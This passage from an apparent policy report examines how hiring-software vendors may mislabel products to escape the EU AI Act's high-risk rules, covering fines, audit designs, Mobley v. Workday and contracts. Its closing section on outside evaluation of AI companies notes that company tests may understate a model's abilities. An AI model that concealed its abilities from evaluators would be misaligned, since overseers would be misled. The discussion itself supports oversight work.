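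A broad threshold is easier to justify if the duties just above it are light. Suppose every maker of hiring software had to register its product, and registration cost €2,000. Pretending that a product has nothing to do with hiring would save only €2,000 at this first step, and if 5% of vendors who did this were caught, a €40,000 fine would cancel the expected gain. A second, narrower threshold could trigger the expensive duties. Vendors would still be tempted to stay below it, but the authority would have a list of products to inspect.

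### Proposals for redrafting

Yew and colleagues recommend clarifying that adding a person or ordinary software to an AI system does not take it out of scope. They and the legal scholar Sandra Wachter also suggest that independent third parties assess risk. FRA wants a narrow exemption and a broad definition of AI. The European Commission's May 2026 draft contains some of these ideas, though it may not have taken them from these sources.

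| Proposal | Position in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| A human layer does not remove a system from scope | Mostly adopted for high-risk classification |
| A software layer does not remove a system from scope | Partly covered by the rule on combined systems |
| Read the exemption narrowly | Adopted |
| Delete exemption conditions that providers abuse | Not adopted, but the Commission has the power to do so |
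| Independent assessment | Not adopted for the exemption; providers still assess themselves |

The clarification about human layers is worth having because it closes off an argument without adding duties for anyone who classified their product honestly. Yew and colleagues mainly worried that a vendor could deny that an advisory tool is an AI system at all, whereas the Commission's draft addresses the later question of whether an AI system is high-risk. A binding amendment could settle both questions.

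Relabeling is harder to prevent when a system combines AI with simpler software. If an AI model tags applications and a fixed formula adds up the tags, the Commission's rule on combined systems probably prevents the tagging component from using the exemption, because it feeds an influential output. But the rule helps only once an authority accepts that the tagger is AI. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI leave out some simpler systems, and FRA objects because such systems can also discriminate. Some scholars would go further and turn the AI Act into a "Software Act" that explicitly covers rule-based programs. This would make reverse AI-washing pointless, but it would also regulate a huge number of ordinary products, and Yew and colleagues doubt that it would have enough public support.

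FRA's proposal to delete abused conditions is useful as a deterrent. But the Commission may delete a condition only if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that protection requires it, so it would need records of how providers use the exemption. Deletion would also affect providers that had used the condition properly. Without the condition on preparatory tasks, for example, the program that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions might become high-risk.

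Having someone other than the vendor classify a system addresses what Yew and colleagues call the "self-grading loophole". But they note that the AI Act's recitals favour limiting outside assessments for now because certifiers lack experience. An assessor whom the vendor chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, and New York City's experience shows that a client can pay for an audit and then withhold it.

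Requiring an outside assessment of every exemption claim would be expensive, and the assessors might not be very independent. A more promising rule would require an assessment only when a program produces a separate output about an individual, such as a label or summary, and would let the authority assign the assessor. Calendar tools and legal search programs would avoid the fee. Vendors would then have a reason to present individual outputs as general information, but an assessor would be less likely to accept that claim if each applicant's name appeared next to a different result.

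## How can authorities, buyers and courts test a label?

Even a well-written threshold achieves little if nobody can check the labels that vendors choose. In the EU, checking a claim to the Article 6(3) exemption starts with two documents that the vendor writes: its assessment and its entry in the EU database.

### What the provider has to disclose

The European Commission's draft guidelines list four things that the written assessment should contain. An authority can compare each of them with other evidence.

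| The assessment should explain | Evidence to compare it with |
|---|---|
| The system's intended purpose | The website, sales presentations and instructions |
| Which listed use the system falls under | What customers actually use it for |
| Which exemption condition applies, and why | What a recruiter sees on the screen for each applicant |
| Why the system does not profile people | The personal data it processes and the fields it fills in |

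The easiest test is to compare the label with the provider's marketing, which a journalist or a competitor can often do from public material. If a provider promises the five best candidates on its website, it can't rely on a manual that says the program only organises files, because promotional material also counts towards the intended purpose. This kind of check has changed behaviour at least once, when Tesla revised its marketing after California ruled that the names of its driving features were misleading. But it mostly catches careless vendors, because a careful one will use the same modest description everywhere.

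The Act gives authorities, but not buyers or applicants, a right to see the assessment. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, also lets public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider if necessary.

The public has to rely on the database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending registration for exempted systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Providers would have had to keep only the written assessment, as Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The EU's data protection bodies objected that registration supports public accountability, the National Law Review reports, and legislators retained the requirement.

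Recital 22 of the amendment calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but the European Union removed two items from Annex VIII, which lists what providers must enter: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. An entry still identifies the provider and the product, and states the product's intended purpose, its status and the exemption condition.

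The summary is the greater loss because, without it, an entry for a program that "sorts job applications by post", for example, no longer has to show whether the applicants or the program chose the post. The exemption probably depends on who chose. Deleting the summary saves providers very little work, since they still have to explain their reasons in the written assessment.

### Reopening the classification

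Article 80 of the AI Act requires a market surveillance authority to evaluate an exempted system once it has "sufficient reason" to consider the system high-risk (full text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That reason could come from the database, a news report or a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file a complaint. The authority applies the four exemption conditions and the Commission's guidelines, so the guidelines will matter more than their non-binding status suggests.

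If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and can set a deadline. A provider that doesn't act in time risks losing access to that country's market. The authority must notify the other member states. If neither they nor the Commission objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified and the other authorities must take suitable measures too.

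Article 80 provides for fines if a provider misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to circumvent the high-risk requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time therefore seems to avoid a fine under this article.

The article refers to Article 99 for the amount of the fine but does not specify a tier. The best fit is Article 99(4), which covers breaches of a provider's duties for high-risk systems and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% applies only to prohibited practices. Giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request can bring a further fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%.

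For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The July amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. For a small mid-cap vendor with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum under Article 99(4) fell from €15 million to €3 million.

Article 99(4) doesn't list failure to write the assessment or to register an exempted system, so member states must set the penalties for those failures. The Commission's AI Office has broader powers. With some exceptions, it supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can fine such a company for breaching any applicable rule in the Act. It must also publish its penalty decisions and name the company. A hiring tool from a large model developer could therefore face stricter enforcement than the same tool from a vendor that licenses the model.

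No authority has yet used Article 80 against a false exemption claim, because the rules for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027. But Article 86 already has a clear weakness, because it lets people demand an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision about them only if the system is high-risk. An applicant scored by a wrongly exempted program can't use this right until somebody corrects the label, though they may have rights under the GDPR.

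### Finding out who really decides

To find out whether recruiters make the decisions, an authority needs data from the employers that use the program. The simplest data are the times at which a recruiter opens and closes each application. A recruiter who gets through 300 applications in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a CV. Longer times are weaker evidence, because the recruiter may have left the file open without reading it, or the vendor could have added a timer that delays the confirm button.

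An auditor can learn more from override rates by looking for factual errors in the program's output. If the program recorded "no nursing licence" for 40 applicants who had attached one, the auditor can count how many of those errors the recruiters corrected.

An employer with too few known errors can plant some. It might add 50 fictitious applications from well-qualified people, give them low scores and see how many the recruiters put forward anyway. If they put forward 15, they caught 30% of the errors, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 44%. The planted errors don't harm real applicants, but they take up recruiters' time, and recruiters may read more carefully if they suspect a test.

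The strongest test is to hide the program's output in randomly chosen cases and compare the decisions with those made when the output is shown. This test also requires the most control over the software.

| Test | Who can run it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare marketing with instructions | Anyone who can get the manual | Mostly public documents |
| Measure time per case | Employer or authority | Activity logs |
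| Count corrections of known errors | Employer, authority or auditor | Logs and original applications |
| Plant errors | Employer, or an auditor working with it | Control over what enters the program |
| Hide the output at random | Employer, usually with the vendor's help | Control over what recruiters see |

It is unclear whether the results of such tests in a real workplace have ever led a vendor to change its label.

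### An audit of an "advisory" hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses a program whose manual describes its scores as advisory. The program scores 1,000 applicants. The employer shows recruiters the scores of 500 randomly selected applicants and hides the scores of the other 500. It reserves 180 interviews for each group. Each group includes 200 people to whom the program gave low scores.

| Interviewed | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
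|---|---|---|
| Low-scored applicants | 16 of 200 (8%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Other applicants | 164 of 300 (55%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| All applicants | 180 of 500 (36%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |

Since the employer chose the groups at random, they should be similar except in whether the recruiters saw the scores. The 22-point gap among low-scored applicants therefore suggests that showing the scores kept about 44 of the 200 from getting an interview. A program that changes the outcome for more than a fifth of low-scored applicants materially influences decisions.

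An auditor who checked only the total number of interviews would miss this, because the scores changed who got interviews but not the total. The recruiters could also truthfully say that they had departed from the program's advice 16 times.

The program would have influenced the decisions even if its scores were right. The gap doesn't show that they were wrong, because the 44 applicants may have been unsuitable and the program may have prevented unnecessary interviews.

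The result also would not automatically determine the program's legal status, because the exemption depends on the task the provider intended. The vendor could say that this employer relied on the scores more than the manual allowed, though that defence would be less convincing if several employers found similar gaps.

#### Sample size and fairness

The standard error of the gap is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.038

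or 3.8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the true gap is probably between 15 and 29 points. If each group had only 20 low-scored applicants, the margin would be about 23 points, and the employer couldn't rule out that the scores had no effect.

Detecting smaller effects requires many more applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 25%, the employer would need about 1,250 low-scored applicants in each group. If low scores were as common as in the example, that would mean more than 6,000 applications. Few employers receive that many for one job, but a vendor could combine results from several customers.

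If both groups competed for the same 360 interviews instead of having separate quotas, recruiters who rejected people with visible low scores could give the freed places to people whose scores were hidden. The gap would then overstate the influence of the scores.

The test treats real applicants differently by chance. If the scores are misleading, people in the first group unfairly lose interviews, and if they are accurate, weaker candidates in the second group take places from stronger ones. After recording the first decisions, the employer could have another recruiter read the first group's low-scored applications without the scores and offer extra interviews where they seem justified. The employer could instead run the test on applications from a closed recruitment round, which would affect nobody's chances, but recruiters may behave differently when no job is at stake.

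#### What the audit would miss

Hiding the scores removes only the influence that comes from seeing them. If the program has already filtered out some applicants, or still lists everyone in order of score, the test will underestimate the program's effect. Recruiters who have used the program for years may also have learned to prefer the same kinds of CV.

A gap of zero could also be misleading. If a program and its recruiters usually favour the same people, the recruiters could follow every score without question and few outcomes would change. The harm would appear only when an update made the program worse. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average, as when men gain interviews and women lose them, so the auditor should compare results by group too.

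### Workday in court

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most prominent case about whether a vendor of hiring software can avoid liability by saying that its customers make the hiring decisions. It concerns discrimination law rather than an AI threshold. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has disabilities, sued in 2023. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that he said Workday's software, which many employers use, had rejected him 80 to 100 times.

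In 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as an agent of the employers. According to Midpage's case summary, the court found that the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools participate in hiring decisions. In May 2025, Lin let the age discrimination claims proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), Mobley alleged a common policy of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants".

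Workday objected that it does not reject applicants. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that Judge Lin replied that this contradicted Mobley's allegations and that a low score might count as a recommendation. Lin added that if the collective included hundreds of millions of people, that was because of Workday's own alleged discrimination.

Several of Workday's legal arguments for stopping the case have since failed. In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring age claims based on disparate impact, where a practice disproportionately harms older people even if nobody intended it. Bussing summed up the order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In June, Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability to proceed, but dismissed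 a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans on procedural grounds.

In the latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, dated 6 July 2026, the court refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminated. It is also unclear whether the case has changed how vendors design or describe their products.

The case still shows why an advisory label offers less protection under discrimination law than under a law that covers only automated decisions. A disparate-impact claim concerns a practice's effect on applicants, whatever the manual calls the output. The plaintiffs may still have to prove that low scores led to rejections, and the result could differ between an employer that filters applicants automatically and one whose recruiters read every CV.

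Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday disclose its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. A company can therefore sometimes keep test results secret by testing its tool through its lawyers. Without that protection, some companies might not test at all, since a bad result would help the people suing them. But the protection also keeps the results from applicants and buyers.

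### Contracts, registers and insiders

Buyers can negotiate for information that the law doesn't entitle them to. A contract for a hiring program could require the vendor to provide its written assessment, give access to activity logs, let the employer hide the program's scores as a test, and announce updates that change the output. The European Commission encourages buyers to check in the database whether a provider has claimed the exemption, but a copy of the assessment would be more useful because the database entry no longer includes the provider's reasons.

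A government department or a large employer can insist on such terms, but a firm of 20 people usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract. Buyers may also prefer not to ask for them, because an exemption frees the buyer from a deployer's high-risk duties as well as the vendor from its own. An employer has more reason to care whether the label is correct if an authority might withdraw the program during a recruitment round. A contract could make the vendor pay for a replacement in that case, which would give the vendor a reason to classify the program correctly. There is little evidence yet on whether such terms change vendors' behaviour.

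Public registers help people who have no contract with the vendor. Public bodies in the EU will have to register their use of most kinds of high-risk system, with summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection assessments. Someone who suspects that a benefits office uses an algorithm could then look it up. But this duty doesn't cover exempted systems, so a false label can keep both the vendor's full entry and the public body's entry out of the register.

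New York City's requirement that employers post bias audits is some evidence that publication rules change behaviour, although not always as the city wanted. Some employers withheld their audits or stopped using the tools.

Whistleblowers can supply evidence of motive, which public documents usually lack. To fine a provider for deliberate misclassification under Article 80, an authority might need an email in which a manager asks staff to remove the word "ranking" to avoid the high-risk rules. Employees may already have access to such messages. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, according to the text published by Osborne Clarke.

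Internal documents are valuable because they can contain facts that no manual would, such as the alleged target for staff in the UnitedHealth case. But one manager's email may not reflect why the company chose a label, so authorities would still need to compare it with the product's design and how customers use it.

### Outside checks on AI companies

To test whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, an evaluator needs the company's own test results and access to the model, preferably without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous tasks. If outsiders get much higher scores from the same model than the company did, the company's tests may not have drawn out the model's full ability.

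Companies usually give independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research this access voluntarily. METR's review of Anthropic's unredacted risk report showed outsiders how close the company was to its automated research threshold. However, there is no evidence that the review led to Anthropic's later finding that it had met the threshold.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider has not supplied enough information to assess compliance, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The office can request access to the model and its source code and appoint independent experts. A provider that refuses access can face a fine.

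The Commission has begun to question companies. In November 2026, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that the AI Office had briefed an advisory forum on its enforcement work. Questions are a much weaker check than independent tests because the company chooses how to describe its own model, although it can be fined for misleading answers to a formal request. Unlike METR's review, a full evaluation under Article 92 would assess compliance with the Act or investigate a systemic risk. The company could still decide for itself whether its model had crossed a threshold in its own safety framework.
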